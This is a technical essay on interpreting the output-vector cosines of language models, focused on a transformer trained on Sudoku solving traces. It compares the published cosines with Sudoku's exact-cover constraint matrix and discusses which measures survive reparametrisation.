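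Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues make a stronger case for ordinary angles in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024). They accept that the training objective does not determine these angles, but argue from a simplified model of language that gradient descent tends to make the directions of independent concepts nearly perpendicular.

In *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, Bouhsine (2026) argues that the problem with cosine similarity comes from how people train the vectors. He recommends keeping every vector at length 1 throughout training, because rescaling the coordinates would then generally break this constraint. Normalising the vectors afterwards does not help, because each coordinate already has an arbitrary scale from training. His argument covers only coordinate-by-coordinate rescaling, and he concedes that cosines are problematic for models trained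 without the constraint, which include ordinary language models.

His proof also misses some highly regular tables of the kind that one might expect from a puzzle. Suppose there are 81 tokens, one for each combination of a row and a digit, and each output vector is the sum of a row part and a digit part:

g(r, d) = R(r) + D(d).

The two parts use separate coordinates. The nine row parts are equally far apart and sum to zero, and the same is true of the nine digit parts. If every vector has length 1 and each part contributes half of the squared length, we can stretch the row coordinates and shrink the digit coordinates so that the row part contributes 90% and the digit part 10%, then reverse this scaling in the final states.

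| What two tokens share | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|
| Row | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Digit | 0.44 | −0.01 |
| Nothing | −0.13 | −0.13 |

Every vector still has length 1, the table is still centred, and all probabilities are the same. One researcher would conclude that row and digit are equally important in this model, and another that it mostly groups tokens by row. They could not settle the disagreement by examining the model's behaviour.

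### Choosing a version on purpose

Another response is to pick one of the equivalent versions by an explicit rule. Park and colleagues do this for language models with the causal inner product, a way of measuring angles that makes two concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently of each other. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as subtracting a constant vector from the output vectors, multiplying them by a matrix A, and multiplying the final states by A^(−T). The subtraction and the paired multiplications are exactly the two kinds of change that leave the probabilities the same.

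In Sudoku, the row and the digit of a placement can vary independently, so under this rule their directions would have to be perpendicular. The directions for row and box would not, because a placement in row 3 must be in one of the top three boxes. The rule builds the independence of row and digit into the measure, so perpendicular directions found this way would be poor evidence that the network had learned that row and digit are independent.

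Whitening is another option. It rescales a set of vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, and Cain describes it as one way of fixing the coordinates. If we whiten the final states and adjust the output vectors to match, the dot product of two output vectors becomes

g(i) · Σ g(j),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the original final states. This is the covariance of the two tokens' logits across all the positions in a chosen text, so the cosine between the adjusted vectors equals the correlation between the two logits. If the output vectors are centred first, neither a shift nor a stretch can change this number. Steck and colleagues recommend something similar for recommender systems, namely to compare the model's predictions instead of its vectors.

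The correlation between two placements' logits depends on the text. The logits might be strongly correlated on easy puzzles and weakly correlated on hard ones, even though the output vectors, and so their cosine similarity, are the same for both kinds of puzzle.

### Relations that survive both freedoms

Some facts about output vectors hold in every equivalent version. Take a set of numbers c that sum to zero, one for each token y, and suppose that

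Σ c(y) g(y) = 0.

Shifting and stretching turn g(y) into A g(y) + v. The left side of the relation becomes A times the old sum, which is zero, plus v times the sum of the numbers c, which is also zero, so the relation still holds. If the numbers c did not sum to zero, the relation could fail after a shift.

The 81-token table has many such relations. For example,

g(row 3, 9) − g(row 3, 4) = g(row 6, 9) − g(row 6, 4),

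since both sides equal D(9) − D(4). The coefficients are 1, −1, −1 and 1. Taking the dot product with f turns this into an equation between logits, and therefore between probabilities:

p(row 3, 9) / p(row 3, 4) = p(row 6, 9) / p(row 6, 4).

This must be true at every point in every puzzle. The model could never prefer a 9 to a 4 in row 3 while preferring a 4 to a 9 in row 6, so it would be a poor Sudoku solver. The cosines of the same table rose from 0.44 to 0.89 without affecting the model's moves.

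Anyone can check a relation of this kind from the probabilities, without looking at the weights. The same test works for relations among more tokens, such as eight Sudoku placements. Some relations must exist, because any 729 vectors with 576 entries satisfy at least 152 independent ones, but finding the particular relations that the rules of Sudoku suggest would be informative.

Parallel differences are preserved too, because if g(a) − g(b) equals k times g(c) − g(d), the coefficients again sum to zero. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) give the example of a language model in which the difference between "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to that between "lucky" and "luckiest". They prove that, under suitable conditions, either all models with the same probabilities have such a property or none do. The conditions are needed because parts of the output vectors may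 have no effect on the probabilities. If every final state is zero in some dimension, two models' output vectors can differ there in any way and still give the same probabilities.

Real networks rarely satisfy such relations exactly, and stretching can make the same small error look large or negligible. Measuring the error in the logits is safer because stretching does not change them.

Nearly equal probabilities are also a much weaker basis for comparison than exactly equal ones. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) construct pairs of models whose probabilities are arbitrarily close, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, but whose final states no linear map can bring close together. Both models put almost all the probability on the same token, so the order of the remaining tokens hardly affects the divergence.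 *Logit Distance* proves that a small average difference between two models' centred logits does guarantee similar vectors, up to a stretch.

### What the cosines say about one network

Nielsen's theorem rules out using the cosines of a trained model to explain its probabilities, but they can still help describe how that particular network is built, since the output vectors are part of it. As Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, if rewriting the weights can change a quantity without changing the function they compute, the quantity is a property of those particular weights and not of the function.

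By this standard, a high average cosine between the output vectors for placements in the same row is a property of one particular set of weights. It still needs an explanation, because other weights could give the same probabilities without the angles following the rules.

The number of vectors that follow the pattern also matters. Nielsen's shift can set any one cosine to 1 or −1, but it moves every other vector as well. The 729 Sudoku placements have 265,356 cosines between them, while a stretch in 576 dimensions has only 166,176 adjustable numbers after leaving out rotations, so rewriting a given Sudoku model cannot produce an arbitrary table of similarities. But the Othello model of Li and colleagues has only 60 moves and 512 dimensions, so unless its vectors happen to satisfy exact relations, some combination of shift and stretch can make all their cosines equal without changing any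 probability.

The angles also affect what happens when someone intervenes on the network as it stands. Adding t g(a) to the final state, where t is a small positive number, changes the logit of move b by t g(a) · g(b). If a and b have similar output vectors, this raises the logits of both moves. In a stretched version of the same network, adding that version's vector for a could leave b's logit unchanged or lower it.

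## The Sudoku model whose output vectors group by row, column, box and digit

Kniazev and Fijalkow compare the output vectors of their Sudoku model in a short appendix note to their May 2026 paper. Kniazev's earlier post on the model gives the full table of cosines.

### Design, training and accuracy

The model is an ordinary transformer with eight layers. Each layer has eight attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and a block of 3,456 neurons that processes each position on its own. The layers hold about 42 million adjustable numbers. The output table has 734 vectors of 576 entries each, or 422,784 numbers, about 1% as many as the layers hold.

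Kniazev and Fijalkow trained the model on 2.7 million puzzles from a public collection, with one solving trace per puzzle. They went through the traces six times, about 2.5 billion tokens in total, which took around two hours on one Google TPU chip. They cut off traces after 250 tokens, which affected only the longest 0.9%. They used AdamW, a version of the Adam training algorithm with weight decay, which they set to 0.1.

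Shuffling the order of the solver's deductions rules out one explanation for why placements in the same row have similar output vectors. If the solver had worked through the grid row by row, these placements would often have followed one another in the text, and that alone might have made their vectors similar. Even with shuffling, placements can still occur together because the rules connect them.

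Training also gave the model no explicit information about which placements were legal. It only rewarded the model for assigning a high probability to the solver's next token, so any trace of the rules in the output vectors came from the solver's behaviour. Giannoulis and colleagues had used a special objective that depended on which next tokens were valid, but Kniazev and Fijalkow found that the ordinary objective gave comparable accuracy.

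On 150,000 puzzles not used in training, the model fills 98.4% of cells correctly and solves 97.5% of grids completely. If errors were independent across cells, it would completely solve only about 45% of puzzles with 50 empty cells. The errors must therefore be concentrated in a few grids, where on average about 64% of the cells are wrong (1.6% divided by 2.5%).

Kniazev and Fijalkow don't say whether the model uses one table for both input and output. They took the architecture from Giannoulis and colleagues, who used a GPT-2 model, which normally shares the table. If this model does too, some of the similarities below may come from how the network reads placements rather than how it scores them.

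### The table of cosines

The table below gives all the values from Kniazev's post and adds whether the rules allow both placements in one grid.

| What the pair shares | Allowed together? | Mean cosine | Standard deviation | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | yes | −0.0003 | 0.0074 | 349,920 |
| Row | yes | −0.0181 | 0.0072 | 34,992 |
| Column | yes | −0.0176 | 0.0074 | 34,992 |
| Box | yes | −0.0060 | 0.0073 | 23,328 |
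| Row and box | yes | −0.0317 | 0.0079 | 11,664 |
| Column and box | yes | −0.0350 | 0.0083 | 11,664 |
| Digit | yes | −0.0206 | 0.0203 | 43,740 |
| Row, column and box (same cell) | no | 0.2158 | 0.0223 | 5,832 |
| Row and digit | no | 0.2004 | 0.0210 | 4,374 |
| Column and digit | no | 0.1962 | 0.0234 | 4,374 |
| Box and digit | no | 0.0712 | 0.0226 | 2,916 |
| Row, box and digit | no | 0.3645 | 0.0251 | 1,458 |
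| Column, box and digit | no | 0.3788 | 0.0259 | 1,458 |
| Everything (a token with itself) | – | 1 | – | 729 |

The counts include every pair twice, except in the last row, where each token meets itself once.

All six kinds of pair that the rules exclude have positive means, and the seven kinds that the rules allow have means at or slightly below zero. For example, pairs that share only the row, such as a 9 in row 3, column 5 and a 4 in row 3, column 8, average −0.018. Pairs that share only the digit, such as the same 9 and a 9 in row 6, column 8, average −0.021. The rules exclude pairs that share both the row and the digit, such as the same 9 and a 9 in row 3, column 8, and these average 0.200.

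The vectors therefore group by "9 in row 3" and not by "row 3" or "9" separately. By contrast, in the earlier 81-token table, which added a row part to a digit part, two tokens that shared only a row had a cosine of 0.44. The vectors also group by cell, and not by row or column separately. Two placements of different digits have an average cosine of 0.216 if they are in the same cell, but −0.018 if they share only the row or only the column.

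The output vectors group less strongly by box. For the same digit in two cells that share a box but not a row or column, the mean cosine is only 0.071, about a third of the value for cells that share a row or column. The rules of Sudoku are the same for all three, since a digit may appear only once in each row, column or box.

The standard deviations are small, so most pairs have cosines close to their group's mean. If the cosines in each group roughly follow a bell curve, nearly all of a placement's 28 nearest neighbours should be among the 28 placements it excludes, compared with 4% by chance. The few exceptions would mostly involve the four excluded placements that share only the box and the digit, because their cosines are closest to those of allowed pairs.

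Pairs that share only a digit vary almost three times as much as the other allowed pairs, possibly because this group mixes different spatial relations. A 9 in row 3, column 5 and a 9 in row 1, column 8 are in neighbouring boxes that cover the same three rows, while a 9 in row 8, column 2 is in a box that shares no rows or columns with either. The post's 13 kinds of pair don't separate these cases, so any difference between them would appear only as extra spread.

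### Comparison with random vectors

Kniazev's post gives no random baseline, but chance could not plausibly produce these cosines. In a random table of this size, the highest cosine would typically be about 0.19. The Sudoku table has five groups with mean cosines above that, containing 8,748 pairs in total.

Unrelated placements are closer to perpendicular than random vectors would be, but total similarity is no lower than in a random table. We can measure total similarity, regardless of sign, by summing the squared cosines between one placement and the 728 others. In a random table, this sum would be about 728/576, or 1.26. To find how much each kind of pair contributes in the Sudoku table, we add the squares of the mean and standard deviation of its cosines, then multiply by the number of such pairs per placement.

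| Other placements | Number | Sum of squares, Sudoku | Sum of squares, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded by the rules | 28 | 1.43 | 0.05 |
| Allowed by the rules | 700 | 0.15 | 1.22 |
| All | 728 | 1.58 | 1.26 |

About 90% of the total comes from the 28 excluded placements, compared with 4% in a random table. Training has concentrated the overlap between vectors in the pairs that the rules connect and removed most of it elsewhere. A mean cosine of 0.2 stands out clearly because the other pairs overlap so little.

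### How far the average vector is from zero

The cosines would be hard to interpret if the output vectors shared a large common component. Kniazev does not say in the post whether the vectors were centred first, but the table allows a check.

Let m be the average of the 729 placement vectors. Its squared length is

|m|² = (1/729²) Σ g(i) · g(j),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs, including each token with itself. If every vector has length 1, the dot products are cosines and |m|² is simply the average of the whole similarity matrix. The post's way of counting pairs is convenient here because it already includes everything in the sum.

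Multiplying each mean in the table by its number of pairs and adding the results gives about 1,840. Dividing by 531,441 gives 0.0035, whose square root is 0.059, so the average vector is about 6% as long as a single output vector. Even for independent random vectors, this ratio would be about 1/√729, or 0.037.

Language models trained on ordinary text can be very different. *Mech Interp Puzzle 1* reports a mean cosine similarity between token embeddings of above 0.9 for the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo and close to 0.3 for GPT-2 Small. If all the embeddings in a model had the same length, their average would be about 95% as long as a single embedding in GPT-Neo and about 55% as long in GPT-2 Small.

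Centring the Sudoku vectors would lower most cosines by only 0.003 or 0.004. For example, the mean for two digits in the same cell would fall from 0.216 to 0.213. This assumes that the vectors have about the same length, but the post does not give their lengths. If the lengths vary, the result describes the average direction, not the average vector.

The average may be near zero because Sudoku uses its tokens so evenly. Adam moves the average when it scales the tokens' updates differently, and in ordinary text some tokens are thousands of times more common than others. In a large collection of Sudoku puzzles, each digit should appear in each cell about equally often, so the scaling factors would be similar and the updates would nearly cancel.

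The cosines still depend on how the entries of the output vectors are scaled. When Kniazev and Fijalkow measure the effects of individual neurons, they build the learned numbers that multiply the entries of the final state into the output table, but they don't say whether they did the same for the cosines. If these 576 numbers differ a lot, including them would change the cosines.

### Kniazev's interpretation

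The post presents the table as the last piece of evidence that the model has learned the rules of Sudoku. The paper more cautiously notes that the output vectors are organised by row, column and box, and that pairs of the same kind have nearly identical cosines. It does not count this among its main findings, which concern the residual stream, attention heads and neurons.

For pairs that share a digit, the mean cosine is 0.200 for rows and 0.196 for columns. Kniazev also suggests that such similar values may mean that the model gives rows and columns equal importance, but cosines are a poor measure of importance because stretching can change them. A simpler explanation is that flipping a Sudoku grid along its diagonal swaps its rows and columns and leaves a valid Sudoku. The solver treats rows and columns alike, so there was little in the training data to make the model treat them differently.

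Nothing in the architecture forced the values for rows and columns to match, so their close agreement still makes it less likely that the row pattern is an accident of one starting point.

Kniazev also connects the table to an experiment on a single puzzle. The cell in row 2, column 6 could only hold an 8, and the model gave an 8 there a probability of almost 1. When he subtracted the probe direction for an 8 in row 2 from the residual stream, that probability fell, but the lost probability moved mostly to other digits in the same cell. He suggests that the nine output vectors for a cell share a component, which keeps probability on the cell even when the digit is uncertain.

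The cosines support this idea. If all vectors have length 1, the average of a cell's nine vectors has length 0.55. Adding a vector of length 1 in that direction to the final state would raise the logits of the cell's nine placements by about 0.55 each, but it would raise the logit of a placement in another cell of the same row but a different box by only about 0.01.

The slightly negative cosines in the table explain why the effect is so specific. A 9 in row 3, column 8 has a mean cosine of 0.200 with the 9 in column 5 of that row, but −0.018 with each of the eight other digits in column 5. These nine cosines add up to 0.056. Sharing a row but not a digit therefore has a small effect on any one pair, but eight such pairs together cancel most of the similarity from the matching digit.

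This arithmetic shows that the output vectors could let the model choose a cell and a digit separately. Kniazev's experiment changed the residual stream, not the output vectors, so it does not show that the vectors' common component caused the result.

### One training run

All the cosines come from one trained model. Sudoku's symmetry provides some repetition, since the same pattern appears for nine rows, nine columns and nine digits, but all the vectors were trained together in a single run. Another random start might produce the same groups with different cosines. The weak similarity within boxes, for example, could be typical of such models or peculiar to this one.

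Kniazev and Fijalkow tested only one architecture on one type of puzzle, and they say they don't know whether their findings hold for other model sizes or for traces without backtracking. They also leave open when during training the output vectors begin to group by the rules. The grouping might help the model learn to solve puzzles if it appears before the model can solve them, but if it appears only afterwards, it might be a by-product of weight decay simplifying a model that already works.

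The most important missing comparison is with vectors made from counts of neighbouring tokens in the solving traces. The paper links to the code, the dataset and a trained copy of the model, so others could make this comparison. Training takes about two hours, so they could also easily repeat the experiment from several random starts and save the output vectors during training.

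## Comparing the Sudoku vectors with the rules written as a matrix

Two output vectors in the Sudoku model are similar when the rules do not allow the two placements together in one grid, but some of these excluded pairs average a cosine of 0.38 and others only 0.07. We cannot tell from a yes-or-no list of excluded pairs whether this variation fits the rules, but writing the rules as a matrix gives an expected cosine for every pair.

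Kniazev and Fijalkow did not make this comparison. The results below come from arithmetic on the average cosines published for their model.

### The 324 requirements

Sudoku is an exact cover problem. Such a problem has a list of requirements and a list of choices, each choice fulfils some of the requirements, and the task is to pick choices that together fulfil every requirement exactly once. In Sudoku the choices are the 729 placements. The requirements come in four groups of 81:

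- each cell holds a digit
- each row contains each digit
- each column contains each digit
- each box contains each digit

Every placement fulfils four requirements, one from each group. A 9 in row 3, column 5 fills that cell and supplies the 9 for row 3, for column 5 and for the top middle box. A finished grid has 81 placements, which fulfil each of the 4 × 81 = 324 requirements exactly once.

The constraint matrix has a row for each placement and a column for each requirement, with a 1 where the placement fulfils the requirement and a 0 elsewhere. Two placements exclude each other exactly when they have a 1 in the same column. The 9 in row 3, column 5 excludes 28 other placements. Of these, 24 share one requirement with it, and the other four share two because they are 9s in the same box and the same row or column.

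If the model's output vectors were the rows of this matrix, each would have four ones and therefore a length of 2. The cosine of two vectors would then be the number of requirements they share divided by 4.

| What the pair shares | Requirements in common | Cosine from the matrix | Measured mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2158 |
| Row and digit | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2004 |
| Column and digit | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1962 |
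| Box and digit | 1 | 0.25 | 0.0712 |
| Row, box and digit | 2 | 0.5 | 0.3645 |
| Column, box and digit | 2 | 0.5 | 0.3788 |
| Any allowed combination | 0 | 0 | −0.0350 to −0.0003 |

The measured values for a shared cell or row are about 80% to 86% of what the matrix gives, and the value for a shared column is just under 80%. Pairs that share two requirements reach about 75%. The value for a shared box is much lower, at 28%.

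Over all pairs of placements, the correlation between the measured cosines and the matrix cosines is about 0.93. The correlation with the yes-or-no list is 0.89, so counting the shared requirements explains some of the variation among the excluded pairs. Centring hardly affects the comparison, since it would lower the matrix cosine of 0.25 only to 0.24.

The matrix is a rather rigid standard, though. It makes the four requirements equally important and all 324 of them perpendicular to one another, and nothing in the training forces a network to do either. A looser description lets each requirement have a vector of its own, of any length and direction:

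g(r, c, d) = C(r, c) + R(r, d) + K(c, d) + B(b, d)

Here r, c and d are the row, column and digit, and b is the box that contains the cell. For example, each of the 81 placements in row 3 contains one of the nine vectors R(3, 1) to R(3, 9), and the nine placements of a 9 in that row all contain R(3, 9). The rows of the constraint matrix are a special case of this form.

### Why only 249 of them are independent

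The 324 vectors used to describe the 729 give less freedom than their number suggests, because some of the requirements repeat information in others. For example, row 3 has 18 requirements, one for each of its nine cells and one for each of the nine digits. Counting the row's placements by cell or by digit gives the same total, so a set of placements that meets 17 of these requirements exactly once must also meet the last one exactly once.

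Dukes and Nimegeers (2023), in *The linear system for Sudoku and a fractional completion threshold*, worked out how many independent requirements remain. They were studying a relaxed version of Sudoku in which a cell may hold a mixture, such as half a 4 and half a 9, and the constraint matrix (turned on its side) gives the equations for that version. For an n × n grid with boxes of h × w cells, they prove that its rank is

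n³ − (n − 1)³ + (n − 1)(h − 1)(w − 1).

With n = 9 and h = w = 3 this is 729 − 512 + 32 = 249.

The 75 missing dimensions come from overlaps like the one in row 3. Each row, column and box has one, which makes 27. The other 48 each involve a single digit. Kniazev and Fijalkow call three boxes side by side a band and three boxes on top of one another a stack. The three rows of a band cover the same cells as its three boxes, so counting the 9s by row or by box gives the same total. Each digit has six such overlaps, one per band or stack, which makes 54, but the six for the last digit follow from the rest, leaving 48.

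The output vectors therefore don't determine a unique set of requirement vectors. If we add any vector to all nine cell vectors of row 3 and subtract it from R(3, 1) to R(3, 9), every placement keeps the same output vector. So there is no single correct vector for "a 9 in row 3". We can still measure how closely the best choice of requirement vectors reproduces the output table.

Least squares is a natural way to measure the fit. After every output vector is scaled to length 1, it finds the requirement vectors that leave the smallest total squared error. The scaling makes the 729 squared lengths add up to 729. For random output vectors, the best fit would capture about 249/729 of that total, or 34%. Shuffling the trained vectors among the placements would give about the same share.

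### Splitting the similarities by the grid's symmetry

We can calculate the fit without the vectors because Sudoku is highly symmetric. The rules stay the same if we reorder the rows within a band, reorder the bands, do the same with columns and stacks, or relabel the digits. Pairs that these rearrangements can turn into one another play the same role in the fit, so we need only the average cosine for each group of such pairs.

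Give every placement a weight, add up the weighted output vectors, and divide the squared length of the result by the sum of the squared weights. I will call this ratio the strength of the pattern of weights.<br>

A pattern's strength is about 1 when the vectors are unrelated and have length 1. For a pattern that gives weight 1 to the nine placements in one cell and 0 to the rest, the strength is 1 + 8 × 0.2158, or 2.73, because each of the nine vectors also overlaps with the other eight. When a pattern is an eigenvector of the similarity matrix, its strength is the eigenvalue. The strengths of any 729 perpendicular patterns add up to 729, and the patterns can be chosen so that 249 of them cover every sum of requirement vectors. The share that the best fit captures is the total strength of those 249 divided by 729.

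Suitable patterns come from combining a choice for rows, a choice for columns and a choice for digits.

- The weights can be the same in all nine rows (1 pattern), differ only between bands (2), or differ between rows of the same band and cancel within it (6).
- Columns offer the same three options, with stacks instead of bands.
- The weights can ignore the digit (1) or differ between digits and sum to zero (8).

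This gives 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 patterns in 18 families, and the symmetry lets us calculate one average strength per family.

The calculation starts with patterns that differ between digits. For each spatial relation between two cells, it subtracts the mean cosine for different digits from the mean cosine for the same digit. For two placements in the same cell, the difference is 1 − 0.2158 = 0.7842.

| | Same column | Other column, same stack | Column in another stack |
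|---|---|---|---|
| Same row | 0.7842 | 0.3962 | 0.2185 |
| Other row, same band | 0.4138 | 0.0772 | −0.0203 |
| Row in another band | 0.2138 | −0.0203 | −0.0203 |

(For patterns that ignore the digit, add eight times the different-digit value instead of subtracting it once.)

The next step multiplies the three entries in each line by numbers that depend on the column pattern, then adds the products. The multipliers are 1, 2 and 6 if the weights are the same in every column, 1, 2 and −3 if they differ between stacks, and 1, −1 and 0 if they differ within a stack. The last step combines the three sums in the same way, using the row pattern.

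One example is weights that differ within a band, within a stack and between digits. The first line gives 0.7842 − 0.3962 = 0.3880 and the second gives 0.4138 − 0.0772 = 0.3366, a difference of 0.0514. Those patterns are almost absent from the output vectors.

The next table gives all the strengths, with mirror-image families for rows and columns averaged. For the constraint matrix, Dukes and Nimegeers find the eigenvalues 9, 18, 27 and 36, in 188, 48, 12 and 1 dimensions respectively. Dividing these eigenvalues by 4 is equivalent to scaling the matrix rows to length 1.

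| What the weights depend on | Patterns | Constraint matrix | Output vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all equal) | 1 | 9 | 2.52 |
| Band or stack | 4 | 6.75 | 3.68 |
| Row within a band, or column within a stack | 12 | 4.5 | 3.26 |
| Box | 4 | 4.5 | 2.97 |
| Other differences between cells | 60 | 2.25 | 2.54 |
| Digit | 8 | 6.75 | 4.09 |
| Digit, with band or stack | 32 | 4.5 | 3.61 |
| Digit, with row within a band or column within a stack | 96 | 2.25 | 2.45 |
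| Digit, with box | 32 | 2.25 | 1.48 |
| Digit, with row within a band and stack, or the mirror image | 192 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Digit, with row within a band and column within a stack | 288 | 0 | 0.05 |

The first nine lines contain the 249 patterns that sums of requirement vectors can produce. Multiplying each line's strength by its number of patterns and adding the results gives about 652 out of 729, so the best fit captures 89% of the squared length, compared with 34% by chance. The average strength is 2.6 for these patterns and 0.16 for the rest.

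The width of the network does not explain this. Its output vectors have 576 entries, more than twice the 249 dimensions of the requirement space. The vectors can therefore fill at most 576 of the 729 dimensions. Even if the other 153 all lay outside the requirement space, an even spread over the 576 would put only 43% inside it.

Within the 249 dimensions, the output vectors are more evenly spread than the rows of the constraint matrix. The matrix's strengths range from 2.25 to 9, while the network's range only from about 1.5 to 4.1, so only the looser description fits here.

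#### What the published averages hide

The bottom right corner of the spatial table has three identical entries because the published averages group together pairs of cells that share only a band, only a stack, or neither. Flipping the grid along its diagonal turns a shared band into a shared stack, but no symmetry of Sudoku turns either kind of pair into one that shares neither. An exact calculation therefore needs at least a separate average for pairs that share neither. The same applies to pairs with different digits.

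The published standard deviations let us bound the error from merging the classes. Even if all the spread in the merged groups came from differences between the classes, the share would be between 87% and 92%. The model's internal directions suggest whether the 89% estimate is too high or too low. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained probes to read whether a digit is still possible in a cell, and for these they did separate the classes. At layer 6, probe directions for the same digit had a mean cosine of about 0.05 for cells that shared only a band or stack, and −0.02 for cells that shared neither. If the output vectors follow the same pattern, the true share is a little below 89%.

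### A test with eight tokens

The last family in the table of strengths leads to a test that avoids the merged classes altogether. Choose four cells at the corners of a rectangle inside one box, and two digits. This example uses rows 2 and 3, columns 5 and 6, and the digits 9 and 4:

| | Column 5 | Column 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 2 | +9, −4 | −9, +4 |
| Row 3 | −9, +4 | +9, −4 |

If the output vectors are sums of requirement vectors, adding the four marked with a plus and subtracting the four marked with a minus gives exactly zero. The requirement vectors cancel because each cell's vector appears once with each sign, as does the vector for each digit in each row and each column, and the vectors for a 9 and for a 4 in this box each appear twice with each sign.

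Dukes and Nimegeers use the same relation in their proof. To show that certain placements generate all the others, they write a placement in the top left box as a combination of seven others. Moving all the terms to one side gives the eight-token sum.

We can calculate the average squared length of the sum from the published cosines. Each of the eight vectors contributes its product with itself and with the seven others, with the sign from the table:

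| Paired with | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Itself | 1 |
| Other digit, same cell | −0.2158 |
| Same digit, same row | −0.3645 |
| Same digit, same column | −0.3788 |
| Same digit, opposite corner | +0.0712 |
| Other digit, same row | −0.0317 |
| Other digit, same column | −0.0350 |
| Other digit, opposite corner | +0.0060 |
| Total | 0.0514 |

The squared length of the eight vectors combined is 8 × 0.0514, or about 0.41. For eight unrelated vectors of length 1 in 576 dimensions, it would be 8, give or take about 0.44. The rows of the constraint matrix give 1 − 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.

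A Sudoku grid has 2,916 such combinations of box, rectangle and digit pair, and 0.41 is the average over all of them. The published averages do not show how much individual combinations vary, and they describe only the directions of the output vectors. If those vectors differ in length, the sum of the original vectors could be closer to or further from zero than the sum of the scaled ones.

### Why an exact zero would be stronger evidence

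A sum of exactly zero would stay zero under any shift or stretch of the output table, whereas a cosine could change. This is because the eight signs add up to zero.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) checks numerically that these changes do not affect the probabilities. The test rewrote a random table of 10 output vectors, with 32 entries each, and 1,000 random final states in 100 ways. No probability changed by more than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

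The converse matters more here, because a different network might have the same probabilities without anyone having rewritten its weights. The theorem about models with identical probabilities covers this case too, and Nielsen and colleagues prove it by choosing one input as a reference and subtracting its final state from the final states of other inputs. The normalising terms in softmax then reduce to one constant per input, which is the same for all tokens. If the inputs are varied enough, the resulting equations have a single solution,

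g(y) = M g′(y) + k,

with the same matrix M and the same vector k for every token y. An eight-token sum that is zero in one network is therefore zero in the other as well, so it says something about the probabilities and not only about one set of weights.

For the example above, it would mean that at every point in every puzzle

p(9 in A) × p(9 in D) × p(4 in B) × p(4 in C) = p(4 in A) × p(4 in D) × p(9 in B) × p(9 in C),

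where A and B are the cells in row 2, and C and D are those below them in row 3. Once we know how strongly the model prefers a 9 to a 4 in three of the cells, its preference in the fourth follows. Marconato and colleagues argue that parallel differences between vectors imply symmetries of this sort, and that in a language model these probably reflect regularities in human writing. In Sudoku, the regularities would have to come from the solver.

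However, the measured value is 0.41, and no stretch can turn a non-zero sum into zero, so this model does not satisfy the relation exactly. Since a stretch could change both the 0.41 and the 89%, the remainder is better measured in logits. This would require running the model on real puzzles, calculating the eight-logit sum at each step, and comparing it with the differences between logits that decide the model's moves.

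### The weak box requirement

The pattern strengths can reveal a weak box requirement that the eight-token test would miss, because the box vectors cancel in that test whatever their length. Patterns that combine the digit with the box have a strength of 1.48, about two thirds of the 2.25 in the constraint matrix. By this measure, the box requirement is stronger than the cosine of 0.07 suggests. But the 1.48 figure depends heavily on the merged classes, and the published spreads are consistent with values from about 0.9 to 2.1.

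Most of the good fit comes from the requirements on cells, rows and columns. Without the box rule, Sudoku becomes a Latin square, a grid in which every digit appears once in each row and column. The requirements of a Latin square account for 217 of the 249 dimensions and about 83% of the squared length. The box requirements add the other 32 dimensions and 6.5 percentage points, while 32 random dimensions would add 4.4 points.

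The model has learned about boxes. The imbalance in the output vectors does not appear in the layer 6 probes, where cells that share only a box have directions as similar as cells that share only a row, with a mean cosine of 0.34 for both.

### Cells that share both a line and a box

The other mismatch occurs when two placements of the same digit share a box and also a row or column. If the requirement vectors were perpendicular, the cosine for a shared row and box would be the sum of the two separate values, 0.2004 + 0.0712 = 0.27, but the measured mean is 0.36. For a shared column and box, the sum is also 0.27, and the measured mean is 0.38.

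Requirement vectors need not be perpendicular, so this alone does not rule out the looser description. A better test is a wider rectangle, again in rows 2 and 3 but in columns 6 and 7, which lie in different boxes. The eight-token sum should still be zero, because each box now contains a plus and a minus for each digit. The published averages give it a squared length of about 1.05, compared with 0.41 inside one box. A tall rectangle across two boxes of a stack gives about 1.23. The figures of 1.05 and 1.23 both involve merged classes and could be off by about 0.4, but they would still be above 0.41.

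The output vectors also seem to contain something specific to the three cells where a row or column crosses a box. No Sudoku rule is specifically about these three-cell segments. For example, a finished row has exactly one 9, but any segment of it may have one or none.

Adding a vector for each digit in each segment raises the number of dimensions in the fit from 249 to 441 and the share of the squared length it captures from 89% to 98%. Any extra dimensions would improve the fit, and 441 random ones would capture 60%. The segment vectors capture about 80% of what the requirements left over, while 192 random dimensions from the remaining space would capture 40%. The 98% does not depend on the merged classes, because the only patterns still missing are those of the eight-token test.

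## Why training might give tokens with shared constraints similar vectors

A 9 in row 3, column 5 and a 9 in row 3, column 8 cannot both be right, yet their output vectors in the Sudoku model have a cosine of about 0.2. Kniazev and Fijalkow report this pattern without explaining it. Several theories might explain it, but most come from work on ordinary text. The Sudoku figures derived from them below are inferences, not results published with the theories. In this section, "rivals" are two placements that the rules do not allow in the same grid.

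### Similar contexts

An old idea about word vectors is that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) tests this on artificial text with 48 kinds of token, where the next token depends on the previous three. After training on 500,000 examples, the distance between two tokens' vectors correlated highly with the Hellinger distance between their context distributions, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The network used the same table of vectors for input and output, so the result may partly reflect how the network handled the tokens as input.

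The idea seems to fail for Sudoku. If the grid has no mistakes, the solver might deduce that the 9 in row 3 goes in column 5 or that it goes in column 8, but it can't deduce both from the same grid. The two placements therefore follow different grids, and the Hellinger distance between their exact contexts should be close to 1.

Words can appear in similar contexts even when only one of them is correct in a given sentence. For example, only one month correctly completes "Her birthday is in", but "March" and "April" both appear in sentences like this. Similarly, all nine placements of a 9 in row 3 require that the row has no 9 yet, so their contexts are similar if we describe them only by what the grid still lacks.

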